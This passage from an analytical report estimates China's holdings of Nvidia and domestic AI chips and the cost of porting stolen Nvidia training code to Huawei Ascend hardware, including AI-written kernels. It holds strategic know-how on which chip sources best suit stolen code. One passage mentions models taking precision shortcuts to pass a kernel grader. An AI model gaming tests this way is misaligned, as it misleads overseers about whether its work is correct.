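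Three weeks later, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) published supporting customs data in *No Red Flags*. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. Much of that gap arises because Taiwan records where a shipment goes first, while China records where the goods were made. The prices are better evidence, because servers arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues estimate this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026, though the customs category also includes servers without AI chips.

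Gigawatts of power are a poor guide to the number of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converted 1.5 gigawatts into "up to 1.5 million" chips, which assumes one kilowatt each. The number would be lower if each chip needed as much power as those in the Super Micro servers. Epoch put the number of chips in those servers at about 80,000, and Grunewald put their power needs at over 100 megawatts, or at least 1.25 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would run at most 1.2 million chips, equal to about 2.1 million H100s if the mix of models were the same.

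That is above the top of Epoch's range, but Epoch stopped counting at the end of 2025. At the Super Micro price, $11 billion would buy another 620,000 H100-equivalents, raising Epoch's median to about 1.3 million. SemiAnalysis believes the largest source is chips re-exported from the United States, and these could account for the rest. Until SemiAnalysis publishes its evidence for this, Epoch's estimate is the better one for 2025, though the stock has probably grown a lot since.

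### Licensed H200s

Licensing records give exact figures, but only for chips approved for sale. The House Foreign Affairs Committee released records of requests to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, of which BIS approved more than 879,000 (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority*, 2026). J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) puts the number at 879,868, across 21 applications between December 2025 and May 2026. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. They cover AMD's MI325X as well as Nvidia's H200, so some of these chips could not run Nvidia kernels.

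The records list the licenses as "Approved, not shipped", but the BIS summary is dated May 11, and some chips shipped later. In July the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls told Congress that the quantity so far was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products in the quarter ending October 25 and has since stopped shipping them, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters story.

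At $30,000 each, roughly what the universities in C4ADS's records paid per chip, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 H200s. Before Nvidia announced the figure, Grunewald had estimated about 40,000. A range of 40,000 to 80,000 seems reasonable and fits Reuters' report that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000.

The same Reuters story reported that around 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. At $30,000 each, they would be worth $18 billion, over seven times what Nvidia says it sold. Perhaps Nvidia has not yet booked most of them as sales, or perhaps the count is wrong.

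Beijing is holding back the H200 chips in Hong Kong to reduce dependence on American technology, and it could reverse that policy in a day. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so 600,000 of them would raise the Nvidia computing power inside China by about half. Anyone who relies on chip controls to make stolen code less useful should count these chips as a reserve.

### Chips outside China

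A company can train on chips in another country. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use about 1,026,000 H100-equivalents abroad, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. That is more than any other single source, including all of China's own chip makers. The estimate starts with known projects, such as a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia, and sites that Tencent and Alibaba use elsewhere in Southeast Asia. It adds ranges for data centers in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, then applies a guessed multiplier to account for undiscovered arrangements. ChinaTalk asked the four large American cloud providers how much of their capacity serves Chinese companies, and none would answer.

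Large training runs seem able to tolerate the delay in sending data between China and the data center, though ChinaTalk cites it as a reason to doubt that this capacity is useful for them. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the same building, and it makes little difference if the engineers' commands arrive a tenth of a second late. Delay would be a serious problem only if a developer tried to spread one run across distant sites.

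Subsidiaries of Chinese companies own some of the chips abroad. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* (2026) reports that such purchases may number in the "hundreds of thousands", a figure the *South China Morning Post* got from one source. The headline applies the figure to chips, but the text applies it to servers, which usually hold eight chips each, so the unit is unclear. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) found that at least two Nvidia customers in California have Chinese owners, so the practice extends beyond Asia. ChinaTalk's estimate already includes clusters that Chinese companies built abroad, so adding the subsidiaries' chips would count many of them twice.

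This route may soon shrink. In November the Commerce Department extended its licensing rules for Southeast Asia, and Nanos and colleagues cite reports that data center operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips.

### The total and the Chinese makers' share

| Source of chips | H100-equivalents | Main weakness of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, bought before a ban | 441,000 | Half are H20s, and some chips have worn out |
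| Nvidia, smuggled by end of 2025 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Nobody knows the detection rate |
| Nvidia, licensed H200s delivered | 40,000 to 80,000 | Depends on an assumed price |
| Rented or owned abroad, mostly Nvidia | 1,026,000 (600,000 to 1.8 million) | Cloud providers do not disclose their customers |
| Chinese-made | 904,000 (560,000 to 1.1 million) | Uses the makers' claimed speeds |

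The first four rows add up to about 2.2 million. Huawei made more than three-quarters of the Chinese computing power in the last row, and most of the rest came from Alibaba, Cambricon, Hygon and Baidu.

The Chinese makers' share depends heavily on which chips are counted. They supplied nearly two-thirds of the computing power that Chinese buyers obtained legally inside the country. Their share falls to about 44% when smuggled chips are included, and to about 29% when chips abroad are added too. A laboratory that considered only legal sales inside China would greatly underestimate how much Chinese developers depend on Nvidia, and would therefore underestimate the risk to its Nvidia code. All three shares cover purchases over several years, so they lag behind the current trend.

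Domestic production is growing slowly by American standards. In Senate testimony, Feith (2026) cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. If a B300 counts the same as a B200, Huawei's output is 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents. The H200s reportedly in Hong Kong would exceed a year of that output.

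So the third premise is true only in a weak form. Although the controls have kept China to a small part of the world's computing power, a thief there could still find Nvidia chips to run stolen kernels on. Several companies each received 10,000 H200s this year, almost five times the number of chips that DeepSeek used to train V3. But frontier runs now need far more than V3 did, and dozens of companies share the national total. The chips that one company can assemble in one place matter more for judging a particular theft than any figure in the table.

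### The Moonshot allegations

Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that develops the Kimi models, is the best-documented example of how hard it is to establish which chips a company has. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused it of acquiring servers with GB300s, among Nvidia's most advanced Blackwell products, and of using others in Thailand. According to Stan's *White House* (2026), Kratsios said the chips were "likely" used to train Moonshot's models. He also accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, which means training on its outputs, to build Kimi K3. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed about the remedy and argued that America should embrace Chinese AI instead of banning it.

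In November, Bloomberg reported on financing documents for a smaller deal inside China. According to Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, the documents describe an August contract for Moonshot to rent 32 Super Micro servers with B300 chips in Qingyang, a computing hub in western China. The servers' owner, Lingmeixin, describes itself on its website as a drone distributor. It had bought the servers from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks, and had borrowed 200 million yuan against the servers and the Moonshot contract. The documents don't explain how the drinks company got the servers.

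Moonshot disputes the documents, saying it has no business relationship with Lingmeixin and neither took part in the financing nor approved it. After Bloomberg asked for comment, Moonshot's name no longer appeared in the records. Nvidia said the companies involved are not its customers and get no support from it, and Super Micro said it does no business with them. Bloomberg could not confirm whether anyone had obtained an export license.

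If the documents are accurate, Moonshot would have 256 B300s at eight chips per server, an eighth as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3. That is too few to train a frontier model but plenty for testing kernels and running small experiments. The price is more informative than the quantity. The rental would be worth 432 million yuan, or about $2 million per server, which Bloomberg estimates is 350% above the American rate. A company that could easily get Blackwell chips elsewhere would not pay four and a half times the normal price, so the deal would be evidence that companies can get around the controls and that the controls still make the chips harder to get.

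The Thai allegation, if true, could involve far more computing power, but Kratsios's statement is an accusation by a government with an interest in the matter. There may be another way to check such claims. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found "fingerprints" of Blackwell chips in Chinese models. Such evidence could show which chips a developer used, but not who owned them or how many there were.

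### How well each kind of chip suits stolen code

If a thief copied the current training code of an American laboratory that uses Blackwell systems, rented clusters abroad would suit that code best. They can have the same chips and network as the laboratory's own clusters, in which case the kernels, communication code and parallelism plan might all work with few changes.

The drawback of renting is that the thief has to run stolen code on somebody else's machines. The operator knows who pays, which servers the customer uses and how heavily, and it may hold copies of the files. Patel and colleagues argue that renting therefore lets the United States monitor Chinese laboratories and cut them off almost instantly. They were arguing against a ban on such rentals, and they describe what the United States could do more than what it does. An operator with thousands of busy chips has no particular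 reason to inspect a customer's kernels, and would be unlikely to recognize a stolen one. Its records are more likely to help investigators after a theft than to prevent one. A cluster owned by the thief's own subsidiary offers the same hardware without an independent operator, which makes it the most attractive option.

Smuggled chips don't involve a foreign operator, and many are recent. Epoch estimates that about half of those smuggled in 2025 were Blackwell. But one dealer told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and a developer who buys this way ends up with different kinds of chips in different places. A server that arrives whole keeps the fast links between its eight chips, so stolen kernels should run well on it. The parallelism plan would suit this hardware less well, because it assumes thousands of identical chips on one network. Nvidia also doesn't service smuggled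 clusters. The high average price in the customs data suggests that smugglers now move complete AI servers, and a buyer with enough money could perhaps assemble a proper cluster from them.

Licensed H200s come in large batches of identical chips and can run any older Hopper kernels in the stolen repository, but licensing creates a record of who has them.

The older stock is the least suited to running stolen code. Its A100s and A800s lack 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, and its H800s have slow links between chips. The H20 belongs to the Hopper generation and can run Hopper code, but a kernel tuned for the H100 is designed for a chip with about seven times the arithmetic speed. Much of that tuning keeps the arithmetic units busy, so it matters less on an H20, where they are busy anyway. This stock does offer a thief privacy, because the chips are already in Chinese data centers and nobody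 abroad can switch them off.

### Three invented rivals

No real company's chip holdings are known well enough to use here, so this section uses three invented rivals. Each has 100 units of computing power, where a unit is a fixed amount of useful training work per day with the rival's existing code. Because the totals are equal, any difference in what the rivals gain from a theft comes from their mix of chips.

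| Rival | Nvidia units | Other units | Where the Nvidia chips are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renter | 100 | 0 | One Blackwell cluster abroad |
| Mixed holder | 60 | 40 | Several data centers in China |
| Domestic-chip user | 10 | 90 | A few smuggled servers in China |

The renter can use almost everything in a stolen Blackwell codebase, but it could lose all 100 units in an afternoon if the operator of the foreign data center cut it off.

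The mixed holder is close to the average for chips inside China, where Nvidia supplies about 56% of the computing power. If its 60 Nvidia units were divided like the national stock, about 23 would come from old purchases, 34 from smuggling and 3 from licensed H200s. Blackwell chips account for roughly half of the smuggled computing power, according to Epoch's figures. So only about 17 of this rival's 100 units could run kernels that need Blackwell-specific instructions, although Hopper kernels would work on many of its other Nvidia units.

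The domestic-chip user trains mainly on Huawei's Ascends and keeps a few Nvidia servers for experiments. Stolen Nvidia kernels would directly speed up at most a tenth of its computing power. But its engineers could run the original code on those servers, see what it does and check a rewritten version against it, so the ten Nvidia units may be more useful to a thief than their share of the computing power suggests.

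## Estimating the cost of moving stolen code to other chips

A rival that trains mainly on Huawei's Ascend chips must port stolen Nvidia code before most of its hardware can run it. The second premise is that the code would lose much of its value when ported. Engineers need time to get correct results on the new chip. Even then, the code usually runs at lower utilization, meaning a smaller share of the chip's theoretical speed, so the rival needs extra chips to make up the difference.

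A formula can separate the effect of lock-in from the effect of using a slower chip. Suppose an Nvidia chip has peak speed P and runs the code at utilization U, while the other chip has peak speed p and runs it at utilization u. Replacing one Nvidia chip then takes PU/(pu) of the other chips. Only U/u can reflect lock-in, because P/p would be the same for any code, including the rival's own.

The cost also depends on the kind of work. Inference, which means running a finished model, is the easiest to move, because small groups of chips can serve users independently. Pre-training, the long first stage of training, is the hardest, because thousands of chips must exchange results at every step. Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, is between the two. Much of it is generating answers, as in inference, but the chips still have to synchronize whenever they update the weights. News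 stories about Chinese chips often use "training" for both pre-training and post-training.

### Translators, compatibility layers and portable languages

A source translator rewrites a program from one chip maker's language into another's. AMD's HIPIFY, for example, turns CUDA code into code for AMD's HIP platform. Because AMD built HIP to resemble CUDA, much of the translation is renaming functions. HIPIFY cannot translate PTX embedded in a kernel or detect assumptions that the programmer never wrote down. For example, Nvidia's chips run threads in groups of 32, while AMD's data-center chips run them in groups of 64. A kernel that relies on groups of 32 can translate without an error message and then give wrong answers.

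This approach helps less with an Ascend chip. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute on training DeepSeek's V4 models with Huawei hardware, explains why. A CUDA kernel describes what one thread does, and the chip runs thousands of such threads. An Ascend applies each instruction to a long row of numbers, and the programmer controls how data moves between several levels of memory. An Ascend kernel also has two parts. One runs on the chip, and the other runs on the host computer and plans how to divide the work. A translator would have to invent much of this because the CUDA source does not contain it.

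Compatibility layers redirect a program's calls without changing the program. Huawei's adapter for PyTorch sends standard operations to Ascend kernels, and its MindSpeed library does something similar for Megatron-LM, Nvidia's widely used training framework. According to Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology*, Huawei is also investing in technology to make CUDA itself work on other chips. These layers work well as long as someone has written a good kernel for each operation.

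When an operation has no kernel written for the new chip, the program may still run, but slowly. The Shenzhen team recorded one training step of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, and counted 206,503 kernel launches. Several of the model's unusual operations had no Ascend kernel of their own, so PyTorch broke them into long chains of additions, copies and number format conversions. Each operation in a chain wrote its result to memory for the next to read back. The format conversions alone accounted for 40,063 launches and 6% of the computing time.

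Portable kernel languages such as Triton and TileLang work one level lower. The programmer describes operations on blocks of data, and a compiler chooses the instructions for each kind of chip. The Shenzhen team found that ordinary Triton kernels gave correct results on the Ascend but made poor use of its fast on-chip memory. The team rewrote them in AscendC, Huawei's kernel language.

TileLang gives the programmer more control over memory, and DeepSeek has adopted it. On September 30 the company released Ascend support for TileLang and several of its own libraries, including DeepGEMM for matrix multiplication and DeepEP for traffic between experts (Shan and Patel, 2026, *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*). DeepGEMM and DeepEP have separate repositories for the Ascend, so a common language has probably not removed the need for chip-specific code. But the libraries are public, so anyone porting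 stolen code to the Ascend can now start from them.

The difficulty of moving inference to other chips depends heavily on preparation. The research firm TrendForce reported in April that DeepSeek's V4 ran on several Chinese makers' chips on the day of its release, whereas support for new models on non-Nvidia chips had typically come months later. In July, however, *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) described moving two services from Nvidia chips to Huawei's Ascend chips as "far from a recompile". The paper attributed a long list of failures to the accelerator, the compiler and Huawei's software, not to the models being moved. Huawei had worked with DeepSeek before the V4 release, which may explain the difference. A thief who stole code for a secret architecture would start without that preparation, although Huawei might well lend its engineers.

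### Training runs on Chinese chips

The public record of large runs begins with a model that Huawei trained itself. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) explains how Huawei's engineers simulated many possible models before choosing one that suited the company's Ascend chips. Ascends do arithmetic quickly relative to the speed of their memory and links, so the engineers favored wide layers, which do more arithmetic per number moved. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, puts the run at about 6,000 Ascends and 30% utilization. Some of the tuning carried over to a smaller model, *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), and raised its utilization by a relative 35%.

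The largest run trained LongCat-2.0, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan. According to Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, pre-training covered more than 35 trillion tokens and took "millions of accelerator-days", without rolling back to an earlier checkpoint. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* puts the cluster at more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Meituan has not named the chip, but Cunningham infers that it was Huawei's 910B or something similar, because Meituan described it as having less memory than an H800.

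Nobody outside Meituan knows how efficient the run was. Cunningham's estimate that it took about 33 days assumes 30% utilization, a figure borrowed from Pangu, so it isn't evidence of utilization. The model's quality is better evidence, because a run with serious numerical errors would be unlikely to produce a good model. LongCat-2.0 scored above GPT-5.5 and below Claude Opus 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming ability. On third-party benchmarks cited by Cunningham, it ranks lower, near Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

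Two more reports give measured utilization on the 910C, Huawei's main training chip of 2025. The Shenzhen team post-trained V4-Pro at 34% utilization. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) reports 19% for running a model of 505 billion weights, though only as a demonstration measured over 21 steps. The chips spent 31% of the time waiting for data from one another.

| Model or report | Stage | Chips | Utilization |
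|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE, 2025 | Pre-training | About 6,000 Ascends | About 30% |
| LongCat-2.0, 2026 | Pre-training | Over 50,000, maker undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Shenzhen, 2026 | Post-training | At least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs | 34% |
| *HyperParallel-FSDP*, 2026 | Short demonstration | 384 Ascend 910Cs | 19% |

These figures are below the 70 or 80% that good Nvidia kernels reach, partly because whole training runs are always less efficient than single kernels. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for pre-training on Nvidia's B300. *ForgeTrain* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a fairer comparison by training the same small model, with a billion weights, on both makers' chips. With each platform's standard framework, two H100s reached 48.5% utilization and two Ascends reached 40.2%, about a sixth less. A test on two chips leaves out most of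 the communication that slows a large cluster, so the gap could be bigger in frontier training.

Huawei designed Pangu to suit its own chips, and Cunningham describes LongCat's architecture as apparently designed around the limits of Chinese hardware, so neither model was a port. A thief who wants to use another laboratory's architecture has less freedom to adapt it to different chips, because the settings that make the stolen recipe valuable may not work as well once the architecture changes.

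The Shenzhen project is closer to what a thief would face, because the team had to make V4, which DeepSeek had designed, run well on Ascends. The open-source training recipe gave 11.67% utilization, about a third of what the team eventually reached. Communication took up 52% of the chips' time. The team reorganized the parallelism plan, moved part of the optimizer's data to the host computer's memory, and rewrote kernels. Standard matrix multiplications needed little work because Huawei's kernels already kept the matrix units more than 85% busy. The worst kernel, which took 17% of the computing time, calculated the backward pass of DeepSeek's sparse attention, an operation specific to recent DeepSeek models. The new parts of a codebase are the ones a thief most wants, and they are likely to be the slowest to port.

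The team also considered but rejected a later version of DualPipe, DeepSeek's method for hiding communication behind computation. The schedule would have kept two pieces of the model on each processor, whose memory was already more than 80% full. The team could have implemented it, but it would have saved little time because DualPipe hides traffic between experts, which made up only 14.5% of communication time on Huawei's fast links.

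Like Chinese companies, Intel engineers have pre-trained models at scale without Nvidia chips, using Intel's own accelerators in the Aurora supercomputer. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that they kept about 90% of the ideal speedup when they expanded a run from 384 processors to 12,288. They too needed custom kernels and a new optimizer, which together made training up to 1.71 times as fast.

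### DeepSeek's experience with the Ascend

The best-known evidence for lock-in is DeepSeek's reported failure to train its planned R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* cites a press report that in 2025 DeepSeek could not complete a single training run for R2 on these chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers. DeepSeek had some of the most skilled kernel programmers in China and knew its own code, whereas a thief would have to work without the original authors or their explanations.

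When DeepSeek released V4, its next major model, in April 2026, Huawei said that DeepSeek had used Huawei chips for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version (reported in The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*). Huawei did not say which part, and DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used Nvidia chips. An unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained V4 in China on Nvidia's most advanced chips, but Reuters could not learn what the official based this on.

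In a leaked transcript from July, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei accelerators. Cunningham calculates that these could handle DeepSeek's current inference and much of its post-training, but finds no proof that V4 was pre-trained on Huawei chips. Cunningham adds that DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to reserve Nvidia hardware for their most important runs. Feng (2026) similarly judges, in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, that Chinese chip makers have succeeded with inference but struggle with training.

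The real test will be DeepSeek's V5 model. Li (2026) reports in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* that DeepSeek plans to use the newer Ascend 950 as its core training hardware in 2027. The plan could change, and the story relies on unnamed industry sources quoted by a Chinese financial daily, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Shan and Patel nevertheless expect DeepSeek to work mainly with Huawei's hardware and software by 2027 or 2028.

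If the plan holds, DeepSeek will have taken about two years to get from the failed run to full pre-training on Ascends. It spent part of that time waiting for better chips, but a thief who ported a frontier pre-training system in a few weeks would still be much faster than the company that has worked most closely with Huawei.

### The extra chips

Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 can do as much training as eight to ten Ascend 910Cs or 950DTs, but only as much inference as three to five. A pre-training run the size of the one for Kimi K3, Moonshot's model from July, would take about 49 days (range 33 to 146) on 50,000 of the newer 950DTs. The same number of GB300s could in theory finish it in five days. These figures are modeled, and Cunningham used the amount of training data for LongCat because Moonshot has not published the amount for Kimi K3.

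Two measured runs give a much smaller ratio. The *HyperParallel-FSDP* figures imply about 135 trillion operations per second for each 910C, out of a peak of 706 trillion. The Beam run got about 470 trillion from each B300, out of a peak of 2,250 trillion. In the formula, P/p is 3.2 and U/u is 1.1, so about 3.5 Ascends matched one B300.

The Beam team may have tuned its code less thoroughly than a leading laboratory would. Cunningham also allows for breakdowns and restarts, which these two measurements leave out, and a GB300 gains from 8-bit arithmetic that the 910C lacks. The evidence doesn't support a range much narrower than 3.5 to 10.

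Most of that gap comes from the chips themselves. In the measured pair, a port that lost no utilization would have reduced the number of Ascends only from 3.5 to 3.2. A laboratory that concluded from the ten-to-one ratio that its kernels are worth a tenth as much in China would be mistaking weak hardware for lock-in. Counting China's chips in H100-equivalents already accounts for their lower peak speeds.

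Poorly ported code, however, needs many more chips. If the Shenzhen team had stopped when its code first ran, at 11.67% utilization, it would have needed 2.9 times as many chips for the same work. Cunningham estimates that a final pre-training run may use a fifth or less of the computing power that goes into developing a model, so the inefficiency would affect a thief's many experiments as well as the final run.

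### Kernels written by AI

Human engineers have done most of the work recorded so far, but AI agents are doing a growing share. Moonshot had Kimi K3 work alone in a test environment for up to 24 hours to speed up four kernels. Three of them became much faster, according to figures from K3's technical report cited in 吕 (2026), *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The running time of AttnRes, an operation that combines information from different layers of the model, fell from 283.6 to 114.4 milliseconds. Running time fell by 55% for DeepSeek's sparse attention and by 74% for KDA, Moonshot's own attention method. The fourth kernel, for another kind of attention called MLA, came close to the chip's peak speed.

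Kimi (2026), Moonshot's announcement of K3, describes the model's results as competitive with those of Anthropic's Fable 5. It also reports that, late in development, an early version of K3 did most of the team's kernel optimization. Moonshot has released K3's weights, so a thief in China could use the model to port stolen code without any American company seeing the work.

These tests are better evidence about optimization than about porting. They covered Nvidia's Hopper chips and a second maker's GPU, but the published results do not separate the two. Moonshot has not named the second maker, but it calls the chip a "GPGPU", which suggests a design much closer to Nvidia's than the Ascend's is.

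K3 also wrote a compiler called MiniTriton, which turns Python-like code into PTX. On an Nvidia L20, it matched or beat the standard Triton compiler on the tests it supports. It also trained a small language model whose errors fell almost exactly as they did with the reference software. According to the research notes titled *Kimi K3*, Moonshot labels MiniTriton a demonstration, not a product. MiniTriton works only with Nvidia chips because its output is PTX, but K3 could apply the same skill to a compiler for the Ascend, and one good compiler would help port every kernel in a codebase.

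On Nvidia hardware, AI agents can already match experts on some demanding kernels. He et al. had an agent write attention kernels for one small model on the H100. The backward pass reached 45.7% of peak speed, ahead of FlashAttention-3 at 43.4%, while the forward pass reached 42.6%, behind the best expert version at 47.8%. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) reports AI-written kernels for 235 problems on the B200 that were on average 11.2 times as fast as the output of torch.compile, PyTorch's automatic compiler, which is a weaker baseline than expert-written code. The first 2% of attempts brought 81% of the improvement, so a thief could get most of the benefit without a huge budget.

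Results for other chips are more mixed. *CANN Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI-written Ascend kernels, reviews earlier work and concludes that skill in CUDA does not carry over automatically. One system it describes, EvoKernel, raised the share of correct kernels on Ascend-type chips from 11% to 83% by letting the model store lessons from earlier attempts. In a separate test of 102 tasks on AMD's NPUs, leading models made little use of the chips' vector instructions, scoring around 10% on average. AMD's NPUs are small laptop processors, so this result is weak evidence about porting to AMD's data-center GPUs, which are much more like Nvidia's.

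In *AscendCraft* (2026), a model wrote kernels in a simpler intermediate language, which software then translated into AscendC. According to the paper's per-category figures, 47 of 52 kernels gave correct results. All the activation and optimizer kernels were correct, but only four of the six kernels for pooling, which condenses a block of numbers into one, were correct. These are simple operations, much simpler than a full attention kernel.

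The Shenzhen team used an agent, AuraKernel, on harder problems from real training. It made the slow sparse-attention kernel up to 1.24 times as fast and 14 simpler operators 2.06 times as fast on average. The agent started from a working Ascend kernel, so the gains measure tuning, not translation from CUDA. Nobody seems to have published a large test in which an agent is given an expert CUDA kernel for training and must write an Ascend version that an expert would accept.

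Stolen kernels might help an agent even when it cannot translate them line by line. *KLineage* (2026) describes a system that removes the optimizations from expert kernels and, by doing so, learns when each optimization is useful. A thief could try the same with a private repository. But the researchers built a separate library of lessons for each kind of chip, including the Ascend 910B, which suggests that many lessons apply to only one chip design.

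### Why a whole training run is harder to check

AI agents do well at writing kernels because a computer can grade every attempt. The grader runs the old and new versions on the same inputs, compares their outputs, and times them. AuraKernel's grader first runs an accuracy test that the agent cannot edit, then accepts a new version only if it is at least 2% faster, since smaller differences might be noise. The agent also may not move work outside the timed part of the program. With rules like these, an agent can try hundreds of versions without human review.

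According to Kimi's announcement, most models took small shortcuts with numerical precision in the kernel test, which Moonshot judged acceptable. The grader's tolerance is a weakness of the test, because an error too small to matter in one kernel could still damage a training run that repeats it billions of times.

Training software contains many faults that no test of a single kernel would reveal. Chips may add gradients in the wrong order, or the optimizer may resume from a checkpoint with slightly wrong values. He and colleagues argue that such errors are invisible in one step and build up only over a long run. Their system, ForgeTrain, first makes an agent copy an existing framework until every intermediate number matches the original down to the last bit. The agent can change the order of calculations for speed only after it has achieved this match, and long training runs are used to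 check the changes.

The agent's framework raised utilization on both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips. For the billion-parameter model, utilization rose from 48.5% to 50.8% on the H100s and from 40.2% to 46.4% on the Ascends. The Ascends' utilization went from about 17% below the H100s' to about 9% below. In an H100 run with a smaller model, the agent's framework became faster than Megatron-LM after about ten hours and reached its best speed two to three days later.

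Even a careful check can leave doubt about whether a port worked correctly. On 32 Ascends, the researchers trained the billion-weight model for 48,000 steps with the agent's framework and again with MindSpeed. The final losses were nearly identical, at 1.3227 and 1.3226, but the agent's version scored 4.7 points lower on a reasoning test and 3.5 points higher on a programming test. The average difference over eight tests was 0.7 points, so the gaps on individual tests are probably due to chance. A thief who saw a five-point drop after a port would need several more runs to find out whether it was also chance or an error in the port.

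ForgeTrain also had an advantage that a thief would lack, because the agent's Ascend code only had to match a trusted framework that already ran on Ascends. A thief would have to reproduce an Nvidia run on Huawei hardware. The chips round numbers and order their additions differently, so an exact match would be unrealistic. The thief would have to accept approximate agreement from the start, which can hide real faults.

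The thief could narrow this gap with a few Nvidia servers to run the original code on, or with the victim's own cross-platform tests. Neither would reveal faults that appear only when thousands of Ascend chips run together, and every attempt to find those faults occupies the cluster that the thief wants to use for training.

### Current estimates and how long they will last

Lock-in has weakened most for kernels and least for large-scale pre-training. News of the Shenzhen team's post-training came six weeks after DeepSeek released V4, so engineers can move a new model to the Ascend quickly when its designer has published the code and Huawei is on the team. A thief with a private codebase would probably take longer. *Just Security* argues from Google's and Anthropic's moves away from Nvidia that switching costs are "significant, but surmountable". Both companies knew their own code and could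 get help from the chips' designers, so their success shows that such a move is possible, but not how fast a thief could make it.

The ranges below are rough judgments for a well-funded Chinese laboratory that has AI agents and some help from Huawei.

| Part of the cost | Estimate for December 2026 | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Time to port one difficult kernel | A day to several weeks | Few published tests start from expert CUDA code |
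| Time to port a pre-training system | Three months to a year | Nobody has published such a port |
| Utilization lost after tuning | 10 to 30% | The best comparison used two chips of each kind |
| Ascend 910Cs to replace one Blackwell chip | 3.5 to 10 | Most of the gap is weaker hardware |

On these figures, the second premise is true for the first months after a theft and mostly false after that. A thief who does no tuning might lose two-thirds of the chips' potential speed, but patient engineers can recover most of it. They cannot recover gains that depend on a feature their chips lack, so code that relies on 8-bit training will not reach its full speed on a 910C, however good the port.

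Even that limit is easing, because the Ascend 950 series supports 8-bit floating-point arithmetic. DeepSeek is also reportedly influencing the design of Huawei's future chips (Hess, 2026, *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia*). DeepSeek's methods should need less adaptation to run on chips designed for them, and American laboratories have adopted some of the same methods.

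Nvidia's progress, however, tends to make porting harder. Epoch AI notes that the company claims 5.4 times Blackwell's performance per megawatt for its new Rubin design, with another generation due in 2028. If Rubin changes the hardware as much as Blackwell did, laboratories will write new kernels for it, and a thief will have to port those from scratch.

An estimate of porting time stays useful for perhaps six months. The Shenzhen team nearly tripled its utilization within about three months of V4's release, and the agents in several of these tests ran on models that their makers have since replaced. A laboratory should also redo the estimate immediately if DeepSeek completes V5's pre-training on Ascends, or if someone shows that an agent can port a full training system from one maker's chips to another's and match the original model's quality.

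## Working out what a theft is worth to a given rival

Porting takes a thief months of work and sacrifices some speed, but it is necessary only for chips that Nvidia didn't make. An analyst valuing a theft therefore has to consider the delay and lost speed together with the rival's mix of chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues chose not to quantify the harm from stealing particular insights. They also define an algorithmic insight broadly enough to include both FlashAttention and the transformer, the architecture behind almost all current language models. A rival without Nvidia chips could use the transformer in full but could not run FlashAttention's kernels.

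### The formula

Suppose a rival has N units of computing power from Nvidia chips and O units from other chips. As before, a unit measures useful work with the rival's existing code. Before a theft, the rival's effective compute is N + O. Afterwards it is

E = a(kN + O)

where a is the portable gain, the factor by which stolen know-how raises effective compute on any chip, and k is the hardware-tied gain, the factor by which stolen code raises it on Nvidia chips only. If the thief gets nothing useful, both equal 1.

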